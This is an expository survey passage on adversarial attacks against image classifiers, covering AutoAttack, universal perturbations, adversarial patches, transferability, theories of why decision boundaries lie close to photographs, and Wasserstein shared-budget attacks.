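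The margin avoids the softmax, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and named the result the difference of logits ratio. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves this ratio unchanged. Across 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, average robust accuracy under their improved version of PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the plain margin and 48.5% with the ratio. The choice of loss made a much larger difference on some networks. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy when the attack maximised cross-entropy and 0% when it maximised a version of the ratio aimed at particular wrong classes.

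### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves. A badly chosen step size or loss made the defence look good, and readers could not easily tell. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. It combines four attacks:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves it if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The search then continues from the best point so far.
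- The same algorithm on the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the nearest boundary with each of those nine classes. It counts as successful if the perturbation it finds fits the budget.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

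An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the test fail. Croce and Hein applied the test to 49 networks from recent papers on defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence had a robust accuracy of zero, compared with the 64% reported.

The four attacks fail on different networks, which is why they are combined. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, FAB caused no additional errors, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine MNIST networks but usually the weakest on CIFAR-10. The attack on the difference of logits ratio was the most reliable and was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four.

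Attacks other than the combinations built by Scionis and colleagues have also found errors that AutoAttack missed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, cites one that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This attack splits the margin into its two logits, because the gradient of one can mask that of the other.

### One pattern for many images

All the attacks so far calculate a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for a single pattern v, within a fixed size limit, that changes the network's label for most images when added to them. They optimised only v, keeping the network and a sample of images fixed.

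The algorithm in "Universal adversarial perturbations" starts with a blank pattern and goes through the sample one image at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would push the image across the boundary, adds this change to the pattern, and projects the pattern back within the size limit. It makes several passes through the sample, until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

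With a sample of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and an l-infinity limit of 10 grey levels, the method produced barely visible patterns. On 50,000 photographs outside the sample, these patterns changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7%, depending on which of six convolutional networks was attacked. For GoogLeNet, one of the six, a pattern computed from 500 photographs, fewer than the number of classes, changed the label of more than 30% of new images. The networks assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these classes occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many directions.

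Once the pattern exists, an attacker can use it without further calculation or any knowledge of the image. These percentages count all label changes, so they include some images that the network had already misclassified.

### Patches

A patch attack limits where the image may change, but not by how much. The adversary replaces a small region with a pattern of her own, which can be as conspicuous as she likes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch p for a chosen wrong class t:

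maximise over p: the average of log P(t | image with p pasted in)

The average runs over many images and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. The networks and the rest of each image stay fixed. Because the patch has to work in all these conditions, it may also work in a real scene. Brown and colleagues printed one and placed it on a table beside a banana. The network VGG16 had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, and with the patch it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99%. In digital tests on five ImageNet networks, such patches worked far better than a same-sized picture of a real toaster.

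These patches had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) used patches that covered only 2% of the image and were placed away from the main object. The attack maximised the intended class's logit minus that of the currently predicted class, another form of margin. A patch made for one image and one position usually succeeded, but moving it by a single pixel restored the original label. Patches trained on many images and positions were less fragile. With ordinary pixel values, they made Inception v3 assign the intended class in 74% of trials on new images.

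The reason patches work is less clear. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier has to pick out the most prominent object in a scene, and that the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by calculating which pixel changes would restore the correct label. Many of the changes fell outside the patch, and in some images almost none fell inside it. This is evidence against the explanation but does not refute it, because the easiest way to correct an error may not be to remove its cause.

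### Rotations, shifts and colour changes

An adversary can also optimise a few numbers that describe a change to the whole image, rather than a separate change to each pixel. For colour, these might be a shift in hue and a change in brightness, applied equally to every pixel. For geometry, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used three numbers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*: a rotation angle of up to 30 degrees, and horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height.

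A rotation and shift can be described by three numbers, so the adversary can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues tried 775 per image (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts) and counted an image as misclassified if any of them caused an error. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. A rotation of 30 degrees is easy to see, but it does not change what object the image shows. The shared weights of a convolutional network are evidently not enough to protect it against such changes.

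Gradient attacks did much worse than grid search. The loss rises and falls repeatedly as the angle and shifts vary, so an attack that climbs from a random start tends to stop on a minor peak. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds more errors, and that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowers accuracy only slightly further. The clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues saw with pixel budgets therefore does not extend to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues also found that training against l-infinity perturbations did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts, and that combining the two kinds of change lowered accuracy further than either alone.

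### Transfer between networks

Images altered to fool a substitute network can also fool the real target, as the early MNIST experiments showed. Universal patterns also transfer between networks. The pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels assigned by each of five other networks.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They altered 1,000 ImageNet-type images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 grey levels (the l-infinity budget), usually with ResNet-50 as the substitute, and counted how many the other networks misclassified. The table gives results for five of the attacks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches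 and relates them to one another instead of sliding filters across it.

| Attack calculated on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Search for flat maxima (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
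| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on every other network. Wang and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the perturbation comes to depend on details of the substitute that other networks do not share. The more successful methods counter this overfitting. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, which smooths out local irregularities. MEF looks for a perturbation whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, so that it still works if the target's boundary lies in a slightly different place. OPS calculates its gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image.

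An adversary with a good substitute may therefore need no queries to the target, even if the target has a different architecture. However, the budget of 16 grey levels is twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the percentages overstate success against the adversarially trained network because they count every misclassified image. Even the weakest attacks reach about 40%, and most of those images are probably ones that this network misclassifies without an attack.

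The attack's success also depends on how the substitute was trained. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 64.2% of images correctly when the perturbations came from a copy trained separately in the same way, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training. The second figure is close to the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

Papers on newer attacks continue to report gains against networks trained to resist attack. *DASH* (2025) reports average success rates roughly 10 to 12% above the best competing method on three such networks, one of them a transformer, and about the same rate on a fourth. Reported gains depend heavily on which competitors are chosen. Wang and colleagues found that several methods did worse than older ones their inventors had not compared them with. For example, two attacks based on adaptive step sizes averaged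 36.3% and 39.9% across all 13 networks and defences in the benchmark, while an earlier method averaged 52.7%.

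## Why decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary images

The ordinary ResNet-50 described earlier classified about 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, yet an invisible change could move nearly half of them across its decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this a paradox because the classes seem well separated yet also seem to touch everywhere. Researchers have offered several explanations, but according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they still have not agreed on one.

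### Isolated pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that misclassified images form tiny pockets, which they compared to the rational numbers. The pockets are so improbable that a test set almost never contains an image from one, yet they are scattered so densely that almost every image has one beside it. Tanay and Griffin turn this comparison into a classifier that labels numbers above zero positive and numbers below zero negative, but swaps the two labels for rational numbers. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier will almost certainly label it correctly. But there are misclassified rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number.

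The example resolves the paradox by showing that perfect accuracy and errors everywhere can coexist, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks without describing a mechanism. Their idea is testable because it implies that the boundary should be close in scattered directions and far away in the directions between them.

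### Too much linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can move a linear classifier's score by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. With enough inputs, a perturbation too small to see can change the score by any amount. The main evidence for this view is the success of the one-step gradient attack, which treats the network as linear.

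Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows in proportion to n if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the adversary gains nothing from a larger image. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The l2 perturbation needed to cause misclassification of 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the images, and it was equally visible at both sizes.

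They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise, so an adversary can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, at which point a person would also be unsure of the class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues add that if networks were linear around each image, a single gradient step would work about as well as many, but iterative attacks are much stronger.

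### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin prefer an explanation based on how little of image space photographs fill. Neighbouring pixels vary together, so photographs lie on or near a thin sheet, called a submanifold. Accuracy depends on where the boundary crosses this sheet, but hardly at all on the angle of the crossing.

Suppose that images have two coordinates and that the second is always zero. One class is at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The classifier g(x) = x₁ separates them with a boundary at distance 1 from each. The classifier g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ gives every image the same score as the first classifier does, but its boundary is 1/√101, or about 0.1, from each class. An adversary can cross it by moving almost entirely along the second coordinate, which never varied in the training data.

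For linear classifiers, Tanay and Griffin measure this tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. In the example, the angle is 84 degrees. They prove that the boundary can lie arbitrarily close to the data without losing accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary. In their experiments, overfitting caused the tilt. Classifiers with a strong penalty on large weights stayed close to the nearest-centroid classifier, while those with a weak penalty tilted to fit the training images and had boundaries much closer to the images.

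The proof covers only linear classifiers. Overfitting is a doubtful cause in deep networks, since Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary moved closer to the images while test error was still falling. A deep network's boundary could still tilt for another reason, because ordinary training does little to prevent tilting.

### Predictive features that people overlook

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that decision boundaries lie close to ordinary images because networks trained for accuracy learn to use faint patterns that help predict the class. They call these patterns non-robust features, because a small perturbation can make them indicate a different class. A robust feature, such as the shape of a cat's ears, still indicates the correct class after any perturbation within the budget.

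*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) recounts an artificial problem, devised by Tsipras and colleagues, that shows how a decision boundary can lie so close to ordinary data. The class is +1 or −1, and one feature agrees with it 70% of the time. Every other feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted slightly towards the class by an amount η. Suppose there are 3,072 of these weak features and η is 0.054. Each is almost useless by itself, but the noise mostly cancels in their average, which has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An adversary who moves each weak feature by 2η, about a tenth of its standard deviation, can reverse all the shifts and reduce the average's accuracy to 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier at least 99% accurate on this problem is at most 2.3% accurate against an adversary who can change each feature by that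 much.

The example also limits the scope of Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linear argument. When the evidence is spread thinly over many independent features, an adversary with a fixed ε becomes more effective as the number of features grows. Tanay and Griffin's experiment could not show this effect because it enlarged digits by interpolation, which adds pixels but no new evidence.

Ilyas and colleagues supported their view with a surprising experiment. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

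1. Train a network to tell cats from guacamole.
2. Perturb every training image slightly so that this network assigns it to the other class. To a person, the cats still look like cats.
3. Train a new network on the perturbed images alone, with the "wrong" labels. Every perturbed cat carries the label "guacamole", and every perturbed bowl of guacamole the label "cat".
4. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

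In the new network's training data, no image that looked like a cat was labelled "cat". The network still classified the test images with good accuracy and recognised a significant fraction of the real cats. If it had learned what a person would learn from the training images, it would have misclassified nearly every test image. Only the perturbations agreed with the training labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the class.

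This is strong evidence that adversarial perturbations are not always meaningless noise. It may also explain why they transfer between networks, because two networks trained on different photographs could learn the same faint patterns. But the experiment does not show that such patterns fully explain why decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary images. Shamir and colleagues also complain that no one has clearly explained what makes one feature more robust than another.

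### The dimpled manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. They picture all photographs as a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with cats and guacamole scattered across it. In their model, the decision boundary is a second sheet almost flush with the first, rather than a set of vertical walls between the groups. Shallow dimples take this second sheet just below each cat and just above each bowl of guacamole. The network classifies everything above it as "cat" and everything below it as "guacamole", although most of these points look like neither.

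During training, such a boundary would first move quickly towards the sheet of images and stay close to it, then slowly form the dimples. A score that changes steeply in the vertical direction makes the dimples easier to form, because shallow ones are enough to put each image firmly on the correct side. The steepness also means that a tiny vertical step changes the prediction.

Suppose the boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack in step 2 pushes each cat down by 2ε and each bowl of guacamole up by 2ε. The new network must label the lowered cats "guacamole", so it places its boundary ε above them, which is ε below the original cats. It must label the raised guacamole "cat", so it places its boundary ε below them, which is ε above the original guacamole. Both positions match the first network's boundary, so the new network classifies ordinary images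 correctly. This argument assumes that the new dimples are about as deep as the old ones, since a depth of more than 2ε would reverse the result. Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, with directions off the sheet corresponding to non-robust features.

To test the model on real images, they approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They then restricted attacks to directions either along the sheet or away from it. Attacks away from the sheet needed perturbations only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks along it needed much larger ones.

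| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of image space (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate sheet (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance along the sheet, as a multiple of the unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple expected if a flat boundary faced in a random direction, √(n/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

The last two rows weaken the case for clinging. A random direction has only a small component along a sheet with so few dimensions, so distances along the sheet would be long even if the boundary had no special orientation. The distance was longer than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10. The perturbed images are stronger evidence for clinging. Perturbations along the sheet changed things a person would recognise, for example by turning the grass under a plane blue to resemble the sea, while those away from it looked like noise.

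The evidence on the two phases is mixed. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, however, Mickisch and colleagues saw the distance jump after the first epoch and then decline. In both experiments, the boundary was already close to the images at the start, which Daniely and Mehalel proved is normal for convolutional networks with random weights. Training may therefore not need to bring the boundary closer. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer between networks as an open problem.

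### Concentration of measure

Other explanations attribute this closeness to the data rather than the network. If the data are distributed in a certain way, errors must lie close to almost every input, whatever the classifier and however it learned. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) defines such data by the property that any region with a probability of, say, 1% lies within a short distance of 99% of all points.

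Suppose that inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a classifier errs on a region with probability 1%. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that this region is farthest from the other points when it is everything on one side of a flat boundary, for example all points whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33. A point with a smaller first coordinate x₁ is then 2.33 − x₁ away from an error. Since the median of x₁ is 0, the median distance to an error is 2.33, and it is no larger for a region of any other shape with the same probability.

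This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of the points does. The squared length of a point is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so in 3,072 dimensions a typical length is √3,072, or about 55. Half of all points are therefore separated from an error by at most about 4% of the typical length, and a perturbation of length 4.65 is enough to move 99% of points to an error. Better accuracy hardly helps, since even with an error rate of one in a million, the median distance is at most 4.75.

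Dohmatob proved a similar result for a wider family of distributions, including all those with a log-concave density (roughly, a single smooth peak) and uniform distributions on spheres. An imperfect classifier becomes vulnerable once the perturbation exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/error rate)), where σ is the natural noise level of the class, or about 3σ at an error rate of 1%. Shafahi and colleagues proved that even a perfect classifier is vulnerable if the images of each class are spread widely enough over the cube of possible pixel values.

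### Whether photographs meet the premise

These theorems are correct, but photographs are not distributed like Gaussian noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a way to estimate concentration from a sample of real images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) refined the estimate for CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, raising the robust accuracy that concentration alone would allow from about 82% to above 93%. One of the strongest networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined reaches 71% robust accuracy, so most of its robust error must have another cause.

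Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the premise by measuring how much of image space each class fills. They drew the smallest box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. A widely spread class would have a λ near zero. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. With λ at 0.80, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing until the typical change per pixel value is about half the range from black to white. Each class consisted of 300 original photographs and 100 altered versions of each, and a fuller sample would probably fill a larger box, which would lower λ. Even so, half the pixel range is far more than an invisible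 change.

A compact class does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two compact classes may still lie close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore also attacked 192 trained networks, using three sets of images shrunk to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Attacks on larger images consistently needed smaller changes per pixel. On photographs of food, attacks needed a typical change of 4.5 grey levels to reach 90% success against the most robust network at 64 by 64, but only 1.9 against the most robust at 400 by 400. The larger images were easier to attack only in the sense that the changes were less visible. The total l2 perturbation grew from 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values.

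High resolution therefore seems to matter, though not for the reason the theorems give. Tanay and Griffin found almost no such effect when they enlarged images of digits, perhaps because enlargement adds no detail. The larger food photographs, by contrast, contained texture that the smaller ones had lost. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data and their geometry or the design of the networks.

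### How much space each class fills

Salvatore and colleagues shift attention from the images to the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%, then repeated this many times to sample the region. They measured its effective dimension with the participation ratio, which counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

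(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They argue that a region that spreads in nearly every direction must pass close to every image. In a simplified model that replaces the region with an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum.

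Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional class regions, with as few as about 250 dimensions, and these regions were farther from random points. This fits the hypothesis, but the dimension and distance measurements are not independent. If a class region lies close to every noise image, the search stops almost where it began, and the samples keep nearly all the variety of the noise. A high participation ratio may then result from closeness rather than cause it. Samples from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks sometimes looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer, which is stronger evidence.

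### Mapping the boundary around 100 photographs

Most of these explanations predict something about the boundary's shape as well as its distance. Paiton and colleagues measured that shape directly in the input space around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found, up to 50 directions. They also tried 100 random mixtures of these directions and used bisection to find where each crossed the boundary.

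The table shows how accuracy changes when the adversary may use only one of the directions. Its first row repeats the earlier results for the two ResNet-50 networks, and the other rows are scaled in the same way.

| Direction | Ordinary training, l2 size 0.1 | Ordinary training, 0.25 | Adversarial training, 0.5 | Adversarial training, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (closest) | 51.4% | 1.9% | 65.4% | 36.3% |
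| 2nd | 62.9% | 4.8% | 84.5% | 54.5% |
| 5th | 79.1% | 7.6% | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| 10th | 83.8% | 10.5% | 87.2% | 73.6% |

The search found all 50 directions for every image. Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation of 0.25 made the ordinary network misclassify 89 of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary rose smoothly, mostly over the first few directions, and grew more slowly than the number of directions. The perturbations were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction for the ordinary network, but became noticeable at around the twentieth for the adversarially trained one. The boundary was usually about as close between the directions as along them, although in a minority of cases it was much farther away.

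This counts against isolated pockets, which should leave gaps between the close directions. Paiton and colleagues say it also contradicts a later proposal that sharp spikes of the boundary reach towards the images. A single flat boundary would not explain it either, because any direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. The boundary must bend around the image, since a linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries between the correct class and the others, and so could supply about nine close directions but not 50.

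To measure this bending, Paiton and colleagues calculated the principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface bends in each direction, at boundary points near 50 of the images. They replaced the networks' usual activation function with a smoother one because calculating curvature requires second derivatives. At every point measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. On average, the ordinary network's boundary curved away from the image. The bending was stronger in the close directions than in random ones, and stronger on the boundary beside an image than on the boundary between two test images.

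Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, especially near the images. It also changed which classes lay nearby, making the wrong labels found around an image more varied for eight of the ten classes and less varied for birds and ships. Around deer, for example, the entropy of these labels (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose from 1.41 to 1.98. In a second, much larger residual network, WideResNet-70-16, the change in nearby classes was weaker, but distances and curvature followed the same pattern. The training method made more difference than the choice between the two architectures.

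The study is limited because fifty directions are less than 2% of the 3,072 available and each distance is only an upper bound. Paiton and colleagues also discarded crossings outside the permitted range of pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the random mixtures for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, so large regions where the boundary is close may not be universal. The most important limit is that tilted boundaries, non-robust features and dimples would each produce many close directions, so the measurements are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Paiton and colleagues leave tilting and the visual meaning of the perturbations to future work.

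### Whether convolution matters

Both of those architectures are convolutional, so the study cannot show whether convolution brings the boundary closer. The boundary can be close without convolution, however. Szegedy and colleagues first measured this closeness on handwritten digits using networks without convolutional layers, and the artificial problem with thousands of weak features involves no network.

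Vision transformers are a more demanding comparison because they rival convolutional networks in accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined a transformer-based version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The region of images that CLIP matched strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000. CLIP's region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as its region for a real phrase.

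Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks and a classifier built on CLIP's transformer. Without any defence, the transformer was the easiest to fool on food photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, needing a mean squared change of 4.0 millionths, compared with 11.5 to 13.5 millionths for the convolutional networks. At 400 by 400 pixels, it needed 0.61 millionths, within the convolutional networks' range of 0.45 to 1.72. With a denoising step in front of each network, the transformer was the hardest of the four to fool at every size.

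This result doesn't support a general ranking, because the networks differed in much more than convolution. CLIP had been trained on a different and much larger collection of images, its weights stayed fixed while the convolutional networks continued to train on the food photographs, and it first resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Burfitt and colleagues' results suggest that architecture somewhat influences the boundary's shape. In convolutional networks, the area of boundary near the data shrank as accuracy improved, while in fully connected networks the relationship varied from one dataset to another. Isolating the effect of convolution on distance to the boundary would require training both kinds of network on the same images, at the same resolution and with the same procedure.

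## Changing the whole test distribution under one shared budget

A fixed-budget attack limits the perturbation of every image to the same size ε. If one image is only ε/10 from the decision boundary, the adversary doesn't need the rest of its allowance, and if another is 1.1ε away, she cannot make the network misclassify it. Some researchers therefore study a stronger adversary, who has one budget for the whole test set and can transfer the unused allowance from the first image to the second. Her attack amounts to replacing the distribution of test images with a new one.

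### Measuring a change of distribution

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) define this adversary in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. Test images and their labels follow a distribution P. After seeing the trained model, the adversary may choose any distribution Q whose Wasserstein distance from P is at most ε. A transport plan turns P into Q by specifying how much probability moves from each image to each other image. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

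W_p(P, Q) = minimum over plans of (average of d(x, x′)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here x is an image drawn from P, x′ is the image that replaces it, and d is the size of the change in a chosen norm. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can only change what the images in each class look like, not relabel a dog as a cat or make dogs more common.

The norm and the order p do different jobs. The norm combines the changes to the pixels of one image into a single size, and p combines those sizes across images. (Some other attacks use a Wasserstein distance between an image and its altered version, treating brightness as the mass to be moved. That is a measure of a single perturbation and has nothing to do with a shared budget.)

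With p = 1, the average change per image must be at most ε. With p = 2, the limit applies to the root mean square, so a change twice as large uses four times as much of the budget. With p = ∞, the limit applies to the largest change, so each image has its own cap of ε. Mehrabi and colleagues note that this case is the ordinary norm-bounded attack.

An average is never larger than the root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum. Any attack that fits the budget at p = ∞ therefore also fits it at p = 2 and p = 1, so for a given ε, robust accuracy cannot rise as p decreases.

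### The worst case as a knapsack problem

Searching over all possible distributions sounds hopeless, but the worst one has a simple form if the boundary distances are known. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) derive it for p = 1 in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, and raising the distances to the power p extends it to other finite orders. Let mᵢ be the probability of image i, dᵢ its boundary distance, and vᵢ the part of its probability that the adversary moves across the boundary. She solves

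maximise over v: Σ vᵢ

subject to: Σ dᵢᵖ vᵢ ≤ εᵖ, and every vᵢ lies between 0 and mᵢ

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load and may take part of an item. Every unit of probability is worth the same here, so the adversary takes the images in order of their distance from the decision boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. Images that the network already misclassifies use none of the budget.

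Suppose a test set has four correctly classified images, each with probability 1/4, at distances of 1, 2, 5 and 12 from the boundary, and ε is 4. With p = ∞, the adversary can reach only the first two, so accuracy falls to 50%. With a shared budget, she moves the first three and spends what is left on the fourth:

| Order | Budget εᵖ | Cost of the first three images | Cost of the whole fourth image | Share of the fourth she can afford | Robust accuracy |
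|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | 16 | 7.5 | 36 | 23.6% | 19.1% |
| p = 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 66.7% | 8.3% |

Moving two-thirds of an image means that the adversary alters it two out of every three times it appears, so the new distribution contains both versions. If she had to alter it always or never, accuracy would be 25% at both orders. Splitting an image makes a large difference here only because the test set is so small. The optimal plan never needs to split more than one image, which has little effect on accuracy in a test set of 10,000.

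An average budget can also defeat a network that is perfectly robust under a per-image cap. If every image is 4.1 from the boundary and ε is 4, the adversary can't move any image across the boundary at p = ∞, and accuracy stays at 100%. At p = 1, the adversary can leave 2.4% of the probability untouched and use the budget this frees to move the rest across, so accuracy falls to 2.4%.

Under a per-image cap, the error rate depends only on how many distances are below ε, but under an average budget it also depends on how small the distances are. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, at p = 1, the worst-case error rate is at most ρ exactly when ρ times the average distance of the closest share ρ of images is at least the budget ε. In the example, the closest three-quarters of the images have an average distance of 8/3, and 0.75 × 8/3 = 2, so a budget of 2 is enough for a 75% error rate. The average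 over all four images is 5, so a budget of 5 is enough to make every prediction wrong.

Dohmatob gives an upper bound on that overall average for the smooth distributions in his impossibility theorem. For a class with natural noise level σ and an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 4.3σ, so an average budget of that size would reduce accuracy on the class to zero. Photographs may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

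The knapsack problem also has a dual form, which limits the damage from above. For p = 1 and any positive number t, the worst-case error rate is at most

εt + average of max(0, 1 − t·dᵢ)

and the best choice of t makes this exact. In the example, t = 1/12 gives 0.333 + 0.583 = 0.917, matching the 8.3% accuracy in the table. The bound remains valid if certified lower bounds replace the true distances.

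When the budget ε is very small, the adversary uses all of it on the correctly classified image nearest the boundary. If that image is at distance η, the error rate rises by ε/η. With ε = 0.1 in the example, it rises from zero to 10%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that a classifier that minimises this worst case makes as few errors as possible on unaltered data and, among the classifiers that do so, keeps its nearest correctly classified point farthest from the boundary. This generalises the maximum-margin classifier, a standard idea in machine learning that is much older than adversarial examples.

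### Sharing a budget by gradient

Nobody knows the true distances for a deep network. According to Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, earlier researchers used shared budgets to design training methods but tested their networks with ordinary per-image attacks. Bai and colleagues built what they believe was the first attack with a shared budget.

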